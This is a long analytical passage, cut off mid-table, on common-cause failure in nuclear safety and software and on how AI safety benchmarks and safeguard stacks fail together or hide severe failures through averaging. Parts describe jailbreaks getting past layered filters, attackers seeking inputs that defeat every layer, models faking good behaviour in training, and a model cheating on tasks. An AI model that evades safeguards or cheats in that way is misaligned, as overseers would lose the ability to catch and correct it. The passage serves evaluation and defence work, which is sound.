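Suppose the emergency cooling and the sprays that wash radioactivity out of the air each have their own pump but share a power supply. Each pump fails 1% of the time and the power fails 0.1% of the time, so each system fails about 1.1% of the time. The fault trees show that both systems fail whenever the power fails or both pumps break, which happens about 0.11% of the time. Multiplying the two 1.1% figures gives 0.012%, about a ninth of the correct figure.

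This works only for shared causes that the analysts know about and draw.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, between the publication of the draft and final versions of the Rasmussen team's report, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) describe it in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* as the most serious accident up to then at a US commercial reactor of its type. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent backups for one another.

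This was partly because the plant did not match its design. Safety rules required the cables of redundant systems to run separately, so that a fire in one cable tray couldn't disable them all. Lewis and colleagues found violations of those rules at Browns Ferry.

The reactor also had eleven relief valves, which kept the pressure low. Seven failed early in the fire. The other four failed after five and a half hours because they all ran on compressed air from the same tank, which had run out. That left only a small pump, meant for another purpose, to replace the water boiling away. Staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

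Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to their final report. They treated the failure of the last four valves as random and calculated a 63% chance that it would have happened sooner than it did. Lewis and colleagues reject this treatment because an air tank empties for a physical reason, not at random. They note that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank roughly a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

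Evaluators can easily repeat this error with AI. If a model fails four related tests, an evaluator can fit a probability to the failures without asking what the tests have in common.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's numbers, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked an outside group led by Harold Lewis to review them. The group could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were too narrow, and in general "greatly understated". It blamed limited data, poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures.

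Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, although improvisation had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Other errors made reactors look safer than they were. The study did not single out fire as an important cause of accidents.

Lewis and colleagues also explain why common causes are hard to learn about. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1% chance. The first two will occur together about 100 times for every accident, which gives engineers plenty of warning. A common cause can produce all three at once, with no near misses beforehand. The group therefore advises engineers to concentrate on the events that start such failures, including fires, earthquakes, floods, sabotage and human error. These events are few enough to list, and engineers can protect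 a plant against each one without knowing everything it might break.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted much of this criticism. In a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, it said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. In a later history, the Commission concedes that the study's summary presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the uncertainty justified.

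The numbers remained in dispute. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on reviews for the electricity industry's research institute, concludes that the study's central results were most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small. Even a defence of the study thus agreed with Lewis that it understated the uncertainty.

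The review group still called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more, particularly to decide where to direct research and inspections. It criticized the Commission for paying too little attention to small coolant leaks and human error, which the study had identified as important risks. Six months later, in March 1979, a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island. This suggests that the study's ranking of risks was more useful than its estimates of total risk.

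### The beta factor

Engineers also need some way to allow for shared causes that they cannot list. The simplest is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables its backups too. If each of two pumps fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 10%, the result is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. Assuming independence would give one in a million, which understates the risk by a factor of about 100.

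| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

The third pump adds almost no protection, because whatever disables the first two will usually disable it as well. Halving β would reduce the risk far more. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, recommends protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies and power sources.

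Shared failures start to dominate once β exceeds p, which is about 0.1% here. For two components with the same small failure rate, β is also nearly equal to the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.1 between two checks raises the variance of their average by only 10%, which someone computing a mean score could reasonably ignore. But the same correlation makes two pumps a hundred times more likely to fail together than if they failed independently. The importance of dependence therefore varies with whether the evaluator wants the average result or the chance that every protection fails.

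The model assumes that a shared cause disables every backup. Its successors, such as the multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models, also allow for causes that disable only some backups, but they need more data. Even a single β is hard to estimate. If the true β for the two pumps were 1%, the chance that both fail would be about 1 in 91,000, nine times lower.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

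Two pumps of the same model share weaknesses. Software engineers hoped to avoid shared weaknesses in software through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the versions vote on the answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

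Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

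Individually, the versions were very reliable. They failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, one part of the task required checking whether three points lay on a straight line. This can happen in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one programmer handled only one of them. The programs shared no components and the programmers did not work together, so the most likely common cause was that some parts of the problem were hard.

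Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. They argued that its programmers were students who had followed a casual process and tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

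In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson respond that their versions failed less often than those in any Los Angeles experiment with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the Los Angeles group had tested for independence. That group had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A later NASA project used a method close to the Los Angeles one, and the analysis of its 20 versions also rejected independence. One of the critics helped analyse those results, which makes the objection about method hard to sustain.

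Redundancy still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Three versions voting together failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the three together would have failed on about 1 per million.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Using 23 models and three programming languages, the study produced 48 versions that passed the entry tests. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a prediction of 115. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

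Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Given that average, the remaining groups must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a typical single version. So a group usually either passed every test or did no better than one program, depending on whether its members shared a fault.

### Shared failures among AI safeguards

AI developers also rely on layers of protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend, fail under the same conditions. They checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. They judged that three of the cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. These train a model on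 human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or under the supervision of a weaker system. The second and third are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and the first to five of those six.

A more promising pair is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations. The only weakness Dung and Mai clearly assign to both is that a model may generalise dangerously from its training.

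The analysis is presented as exploratory and contains no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate β. Two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. The analysis is probably most useful as a list of initiating events, like the one Lewis and colleagues drew up for reactors.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured dependence directly in filters that check an AI agent's actions before they are carried out. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. A fixed set of rules missed 13.4% of these actions, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. The share that got past both was 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two filters failed independently. But when two language-model judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% of the actions got past both, nearly five times the expected 1.1%. In the beta-factor model, that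 corresponds to a β of about 46%.

Using judges from different companies helped little. A filter's accuracy when tested alone also didn't show how much it would add. Extra rules reduced the rule filter's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The extra rules would still have raised the rule filter's score on a benchmark that scored each filter separately.

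Yang claims only that the data showed no dependence between the rules and the judges, not that they are independent. Independence would not be enough in any case, because the rules missed 53% of the actions in a set they were not written for.

Designers often assume that safeguards that look different will fail differently. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, borrows the beta factor and argues that its layers overlap little because they come from five fields. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested that kind of assumption with seven safeguards on two older open models.

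Some harmful requests are easier to get past a model than others, so the comparison needed a baseline. Two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level. The safeguards did not fail independently, but much of the dependence seemed to come from the requests rather than from a flaw the safeguards shared. This resembles the Knight and Leveson result, in which independently written programs failed on the same hard inputs.

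In every comparison precise enough to tell, estimates that combined the layers' separate results understated how many attacks got through the whole stack. They also understated how often the stack refused harmless requests in one test set, where the estimate was 60% and the observed rate was 83%. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of one kind of attack but 19% of another, so even a measured failure rate may not hold for a new attacker.

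*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. If so, a β measured on older models would be too low for newer, more capable ones.

### Unknown sequences and scarce data

Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove they had considered every accident sequence, and Lewis and colleagues consider such a proof impossible in principle. But a large release of radioactivity from a reactor requires the fuel to melt, so reactor analysts can work backwards from that one event. AI catastrophes have no comparable common step. A model might cause one by helping with a weapon, attacking a network or giving bad advice to millions of people, and each of these would need its own tree.

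Independence is also hard to verify from data, especially at the very low failure rates where engineers would gain most from assuming it. An analyst can easily get a joint failure rate of one in a million by multiplying small probabilities, but showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 3 million trials without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

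Fault trees also usually treat failures as random, while an attacker looks for inputs that defeat every layer at once. Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the filters. The rules and the judge together missed only seven of the 560 actions, but an attacker who found one of those seven could use it every time.

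## Public safety leaderboards that average

Few AI safety benchmarks estimate how likely a failure is or how much damage it would do, as reactor analysts do for accidents. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of checks a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones. Of those, 14 justify their severity levels, for example with earlier research, an industry standard or an AI usage policy. The other 22 rely on their designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

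A public safety leaderboard averages safety results across several benchmarks or categories and ranks models by the average. How much a severe failure affects a model's rank can then depend on an arbitrary detail, such as how many questions a dataset contains.

### HELM Safety

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) ranked 24 language models on five existing benchmarks. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests on subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse. HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam contain a wider range of harmful requests. XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

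The score on each benchmark runs from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the plain mean:

HELM Safety = (BBQ + SimpleSafetyTests + HarmBench + AnthropicRedTeam + XSTest) / 5

A model could therefore score 0 on one benchmark and still get 0.8 overall. A severe category can count for much less, because it may fill only part of a benchmark. If 20 of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests concern child abuse, a model that helps with all 20 but does everything else perfectly would still get 0.96 overall.

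Each benchmark has a fifth of the weight regardless of size, so each request counts for more in a smaller benchmark. A request in SimpleSafetyTests counts for 0.2 points out of 100, and one of the 450 in XSTest counts for about 0.04. A failure in SimpleSafetyTests therefore affects the score 4.5 times as much as one in XSTest because of the benchmarks' sizes, not because anyone judged it to be that much worse.

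Kaiyom and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo each complied with a request in SimpleSafetyTests to write an email persuading strangers to send the writer money. Both models refused every other request in that benchmark. The mistake lowered each model's score by at most 0.2 points, and helping with a request about child abuse would have lowered it by no more.

Averaging also makes the effect of attacks look smaller. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models on a version of HarmBench that adds text designed to get past safeguards, and scores fell by about 26% on average. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 0.913 to 0.625. If this version had replaced the ordinary one in the overall score, Haiku's overall score would have fallen by less than 0.06.

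Kaiyom and colleagues say that their score cannot show that a model is safe, and that even the best models very likely still behave unsafely at times. In 2024 they suspected that the top models were already scoring too high for the tests to separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* reports that the leaderboard had results for 81 models on XSTest by version 1.17.0, and now lists the benchmark as saturated. A score of 98% on its 450 items has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so small differences between top models could easily be due to chance.

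An average across many domains can hide a very low score in one of them. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in 10 domains, using prompts based on written safety policies. The models' averages ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, with an overall mean of 73.2%, but individual results fell as low as 8.7%. A model that scored 8.7% in one domain and 100% in the other nine would average 90.9%, higher than any of the 20 models tested.

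### AILuminate

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives a system a grade for each hazard and one for the whole test, rather than a percentage. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 hazards, including indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation and defamation. Most grades depend on how often the system's responses break the rules compared with a reference built from small, openly available models.

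| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% |
| Very good | less than half the reference's rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference's rate |

The same behaviour can get an overall grade of "good" or "poor", depending on how safe the reference models are. Suppose each of the 12 hazards has the same number of prompts, and a system fails every weapons prompt but passes all the others. Its overall violation rate is 1/12, or about 8.3%. If the reference rate is 6%, the system has about 1.4 times as many violations as the reference and its grade is "good". If the reference rate is 2%, the system has more than four times as many and its grade is "poor".

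The hazard grades make the failure much easier to see. This system would get "poor" for weapons unless the reference failed on at least a third of the weapons prompts. A buyer who looks only at the overall grade could still miss the weapons failure.

The hazard grades also implicitly weight the hazards. If the reference has a violation rate of 0.5% on child exploitation and 10% on specialist advice, a "good" system can have violation rates of up to 0.75% and 15% respectively. These limits differ because of how the reference models behave, not because of a judgement about how much worse one harm is than another, although being stricter about child exploitation seems right.

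Confirming an "excellent" grade for a single hazard takes almost 3,000 trials without an error, as many as a gate set at 1 error in 1,000 requires. A perfect result on 1,000 prompts would only show that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

Averages can hide the grader's errors as well as the model's. In later work on classifying jailbreaks, MLCommons warns that aggregate figures for grader performance can mask systematic blind spots, and recommends checking the grader separately on each family of attacks. A grader that is right 95% of the time could still miss every harmful answer that one kind of jailbreak produces.

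### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety leaderboard on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the leaderboard combines five evaluations, four of them based on public tests. The company developed the fifth itself to check whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This is a crude form of severity weighting, because everything outside the chosen harms gets a weight of zero. But it does prevent a model that helps with a weapon from offsetting that failure by doing well on hundreds of minor checks.

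A model that refused every request would do perfectly on a test of harmful requests alone. The index therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests, R, with the compliance rate on harmless requests of the same types, C. Artificial Analysis calls the combination a refusal-weighted mean. As an ordinary weighted average, it is

Safety Index = wR + (1 − w)C

where w, the weight on refusals, is more than one half.

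Suppose one severe type of harm makes up a fifth of the harmful requests. A model that complies with every request of that type but makes no other mistakes has R = 0.8 and C = 1, so it scores 1 − 0.2w, which is between 80% and 90% whatever the exact weight. A model that refuses everything scores w, so it would get 70% if w were 0.7, despite being useless.

The exact weight can decide which model ranks first. One of the five evaluations, FORTRESS-AA, is named after a test of national security risks described in *FORTRESS* (2025). That test gives each model an average risk score and an over-refusal score, both out of 100, with lower being better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 and 1.4. The table subtracts each score from 100 and averages the results with different weights. A risk score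 isn't quite a refusal rate, so this only illustrates how the index works.

| Weight on avoiding risk | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.1 | 86.6 | 66.2 |
| 60% | 82.8 | 84.9 | 59.7 |
| 70% | 83.6 | 83.3 | 53.2 |
| 80% | 84.4 | 81.6 | 46.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes o1 once the weight passes about 69%. Both 60% and 70% are reasonable choices for an index that puts refusals first, so the order of these two models depends more on preference than on measurement. Readers can be much more confident that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks last, because it does so at every weight shown.

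Scale AI, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, avoids the choice by ranking models on risk alone and printing the over-refusal score in brackets. A reader can then see that a model near the top got there partly by refusing harmless requests.

A harmonic mean also stops a model from winning by refusing everything. The harmonic mean of n results is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. HiveTrace uses it to rank guardrails, which are filters that block harmful content. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content that the filter catches and the share of safe content that it lets through, so a filter that blocks everything scores 0. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean again across related datasets, so that good results on easy datasets don't mask a poor one.

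If a filter scores 95% on four datasets and 10% on a fifth, its ordinary mean is 78% and its harmonic mean is about 35%. The harmonic mean penalizes uneven results much more, but it does not account for the severity of the failures. The filter would score about 35% whether its weak dataset contained mild insults or instructions for weapons.

The Artificial Analysis index is also hard to interpret because it tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety filters. The company wants to simulate a motivated attacker, who could download a model and leave the filters off. But this means the ranking compares complete products with bare models. A business that runs an open-weight model behind a good filter may get better protection than the score suggests.

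### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A refusal rate treats every category of request as equally common, although users ask about some far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose correcting for this with a simple formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. The result estimates how often a user's query belongs to the category and the model does not refuse it.

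The worked example for Claude 3 Haiku takes refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark whose categories follow regulations and company policies, and prevalences from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the four printed results do not follow from the formula.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
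| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

For violence, the formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015. For sexual content, it gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.0090. Sexual content is therefore the most frequent problem, about six times as frequent as violence, but the printed results put violence far ahead.

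The two prevalence figures were probably swapped in the calculation. Multiplying the failure rate for violence by the prevalence of sexual content gives the printed 0.0115, and multiplying the failure rate for sexual content by the prevalence of violence gives the printed 0.0012. The mistake could be in the prevalence column instead, in which case the printed results would be correct. But it seems more plausible that people ask a chatbot for sexual content more often than for violent or extremist content, which would make the recomputed results correct.

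The broader point holds despite the error. All four refusal rates are above 80%, but the recomputed frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. A plain average of the refusal rates, about 90%, does not show this difference.

Prevalence is still a poor substitute for severity. Most of the sexual content that gets past the model's refusals may harm nobody, while one answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. If an evaluator multiplied each frequency by a severity weight, self-harm would outweigh sexual content only if the average self-harm failure were more than about 800 times as bad as the average sexual content failure. That ratio is hard to judge, but an evaluator who uses the frequencies alone implicitly sets it at 1.

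This formula gives rare catastrophes almost no weight. Suppose one query in 10 million asks for help with a biological weapon and the model answers every such query. The calibrated frequency is 0.0000001, about a hundredth of the figure for self-harm, where the model refuses 97.8% of the time. A developer who used these frequencies to set priorities would fix the weapons problem last.

Prevalence can also change in response to the model's behavior. If word spreads that a model helps with fraud, more people will use it for fraud. Prevalence measured in ordinary conversations is therefore more useful for harms that users encounter by accident than for harms that determined attackers seek out.

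Yu and colleagues apply similar exposure estimates to a benchmark on adolescent mental health and add severity ratings based on a clinical scale.

### Weighting failures by likelihood and severity

A harmful answer usually does damage only if somebody acts on it, which may take skill, money or equipment. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, include this step in their measure:

expected harm = severity × probability that the user carries out the harm, given the answer

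Chen and colleagues infer that probability from how difficult each harm would be to carry out, assuming that harder ones are less likely. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rates severity and difficulty on five-point scales. They based the severity levels on an Anthropic safety policy and had people check a sample of the difficulty ratings.

By these ratings, popular benchmarks focus more on difficult crimes than real users do. The average difficulty of harmful prompts was 1.13 in WildChat, 1.35 in another collection of real conversations, and about 1.5 times as high in the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues argue that this creates an "illusion of safety", because developers get credit for blocking requests that few people make and even fewer could act on.

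They also found that models refuse less often when a harm is easy to carry out. Among requests of severity 3, an open OpenAI model complied with 34.4% of those at the lowest difficulty level, 6.9% at the next level and at most about 1% at every level above that. Under the measure, models should instead refuse more often when a harm is easy, since an easy harm is more likely to happen than a difficult one of the same severity.

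The comparison is fair only if requests with the same severity rating are equally severe. A five-point scale is coarse, so the difficult requests within a level may also be the most severe. In that case, the model's extra caution would make more sense.

The short severity scale causes a bigger problem when a score multiplies severity by probability. A harm of severity 5 counts for only five times as much as an equally likely harm of severity 1. If a user has a 1% chance of carrying out the first and a 10% chance of carrying out the second, their expected harms are 0.05 and 0.1, so the minor harm ranks higher. If severity 5 meant 1,000 times as much damage as severity 1, the severe harm would instead count for 100 times as much as the minor one. Risk matrices have the same weakness when assessors multiply the band numbers.

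Difficulty ratings will also go out of date. The need for a chemist's skill is a barrier today, but a model that can guide a beginner through each step would lower it. Each rating applies to a particular model at a particular time, so evaluators would have to redo the ratings as models improve.

Even a sound severity scale may not change a score much if the checks in a benchmark are all about equally severe. When an evaluator weights failures by severity, the failure rate changes by

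r × (s / m) × √(f(1 − f))

where f is the plain failure rate, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the weights, and r is the correlation between severity and failure. In AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, Chen and colleagues report a mean severity of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.52. For a model that fails 10% of these prompts, the weights could change the failure rate by at most 6.5 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, the change would be only 1.3 points.

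### Three more sets of weights

A name can promise severity weighting that the formula does not deliver. Akiri, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, tested nine models with harmful prompts in 24 categories and combined the results in a Risk Severity Index:

Risk Severity Index = (1 + defect rate − refusal rate) / 2

The defect rate is the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer, and lower scores are better. The formula weights the two rates equally and does not account for severity, so an answer that helps someone pirate a book counts as much as one that helps someone build a chemical weapon.

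The index also penalises safe answers that are not refusals. For example, Claude Opus 4 gave a vague, general answer to a prompt about gaining a child's trust, and the reviewers judged it below the threshold for harm. Such an answer does not raise the defect rate, but it lowers the refusal rate, so the index gets worse.

Averaging can rank the more dangerous of two models as safer. Suppose one model refuses everything except requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which it answers in full. If all 24 categories have equal weight, its index is 1/24, or about 0.04. A second model never gives a harmful answer, but in three categories it responds with harmless general information instead of refusing. Its index is about 0.06, so it is rated as riskier than the first.

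Akiri and colleagues also developed their prompts by testing them on DeepSeek V3 and refining them until they succeeded, which 91% eventually did. This puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage in a ranking, because the prompts were tailored to its model and then reused on other companies' models.

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring*, a method for testing models in finance, does include severity. Judges label each harmful answer as low, medium or high severity, and the method converts the labels to numbers (*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, 2026). The penalty increases when more judges agree that the answer is harmful and decreases when the answer includes a disclaimer. The model also earns credit for offering safe alternatives to harmful requests, so many good answers can offset a severe disclosure.

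The discount for disclaimers is questionable. A warning may help a customer who is about to make a bad investment, but a fraudster will ignore it. Akiri and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, in which models often gave detailed instructions for a crime along with a warning that it was illegal.

The weights in *SecCodeBench-V2*, the secure programming test that also publishes an unweighted score, have a firmer basis. Its 98 cases come from real flaws in software at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Several security engineers independently reviewed the severity of each case under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System guidelines, which the software industry already uses to rate flaws. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* lists 34 cases as critical, 49 as high and 15 as medium.

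With 34 critical cases, a poor score on critical flaws is unlikely to come from one odd question. A model that failed all 34 and passed everything else would score 65% without weights. With weights of 1 for medium, 2 for high and 4 for critical, it would score 45%. Publishing both scores would show readers that the model's failures are concentrated among the worst flaws. The benchmark also reports results for each severity level, which would show this directly.

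Even here, the industry guidelines settle only which flaws are worse, so somebody still has to choose the weights.

### What averages do well

The first argument for averages is precision. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) measures how accurately different companies run the same AI model, not safety, but it gives unusually clear figures for its uncertainty. In the first version, the three tests behind the index had average margins of error of ±4.6, ±2.9 and ±1.6 points. If their errors are independent, the plain mean of three such results has a margin of ±1.9 points. A score set by the weakest result would have a margin of up to ±4.6.

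The published index has a wider margin than ±1.9, partly because it compares each company's version with a reference copy that has its own uncertainty. When Artificial Analysis ran the noisiest test 25 times per question instead of 10, the margin of the whole index fell from ±5.5 to ±4.3 points. The index can now detect smaller differences, but repeating the questions does not test whether they are good ones. Averaging several safety benchmarks gives a similar gain in precision only if they do not all measure the same thing.

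An average also limits the damage from a faulty item. The new version of the index corrected the answer keys for two of the 25 questions in the noisiest test. Two wrong keys could lower a company's score on that test by at most 8 points, and its overall score by less than 3, because the test has a third of the weight. If one wrong answer failed the whole test, a single faulty key would have failed every company that answered that question correctly. The items behind such a gate therefore need far more careful checking than the items in an average.

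This protection works against random errors but not against errors that all shift the score in the same direction. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a grader for one model's answers to HarmBench, it graded only 73% of them and often refused to grade harmful content. Suppose a model gives 450 safe answers and 550 harmful ones, and the grader declines to judge 270 of the harmful ones. If the evaluator drops those 270 answers, the model's score rises from 45% to 62%. Adding more prompts would make the score more precise, but it would still be too high. Kaiyom and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing two graders that almost never failed.

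The strongest argument for a public average may be that it lets people compare models. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Companies could choose which tests to report, and outsiders could rarely compare the results. Running the same five benchmarks on 24 models solved that problem, even if the mean is an imperfect summary.

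But most of this benefit comes from using the same tests for every model, not from combining the results into one number. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, lists its benchmark results separately. A single attempt to get help from Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7% chance of succeeding for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The model also cheats in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. The mean of these figures is 6.6%, but it is hard to say what that measures. With separate results, a reader can apply a strict limit to the weapons tests and a looser one to cheating.

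Results reported separately can still be averages. The cheating figure is a mean over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 would also get 8.0%.

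## Safety benchmarks that measure the same thing

If three of the five benchmarks in an equal-weighted average test the same behaviour, that behaviour gets three-fifths of the weight, even though nobody decided that it matters most. This can happen on safety leaderboards because many benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues measured the overlap by running eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

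### Item response theory

A plain pass rate treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which comes from the design of human exams, estimates two numbers for each question (or item) and one for each test-taker. In its most common form, the chance that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's position on a hidden trait, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose position equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination sets how sharply that chance changes as θ moves away from b.

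Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model at position 0 passes it 12% of the time and a model at position 2 passes it 88% of the time, so the item separates them well. With a discrimination of 0.5, the same two models would pass it 38% and 62% of the time.

Researchers see only the passes and failures, so they search for the values of a, b and θ that best explain them. Estimating these values is harder for AI benchmarks than for school exams, because there are thousands of items and only a few hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and checked whether the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half also discriminated well in the other. On AdvBench, these items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination. They kept 68% once the researchers added mild assumptions that ruled out extreme values.

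The fitted values show which items are worth asking. An item's information about a model is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing it. This is highest when P is 0.5. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 2 is as informative as 16 items with a discrimination of 0.5. An adaptive test chooses each new item to be as informative as possible, given the answers so far.

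Item response theory can also separate models with similar pass rates. On AnthropicRedTeam, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of items, but *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for those 67 ranging from 1.19 to 6.06 on the hidden scale. A model with a 95.7% pass rate fails 43 times as often as one with a 99.9% pass rate.

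### Three traits behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, which gave each model eight positions. They then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden traits that could explain the correlations between the eight. This step used the 134 models with a valid grade on every item.

One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

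| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Grading method | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harm | 296 | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harm | 438 | language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harm | 676 | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests | 1,318 | language model | refusal strictness, reversed |
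| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 817 | text similarity | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harm | 802 | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harm | 520 | matching set phrases | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | harm in health questions | 200 | matching set phrases | contextual harm |

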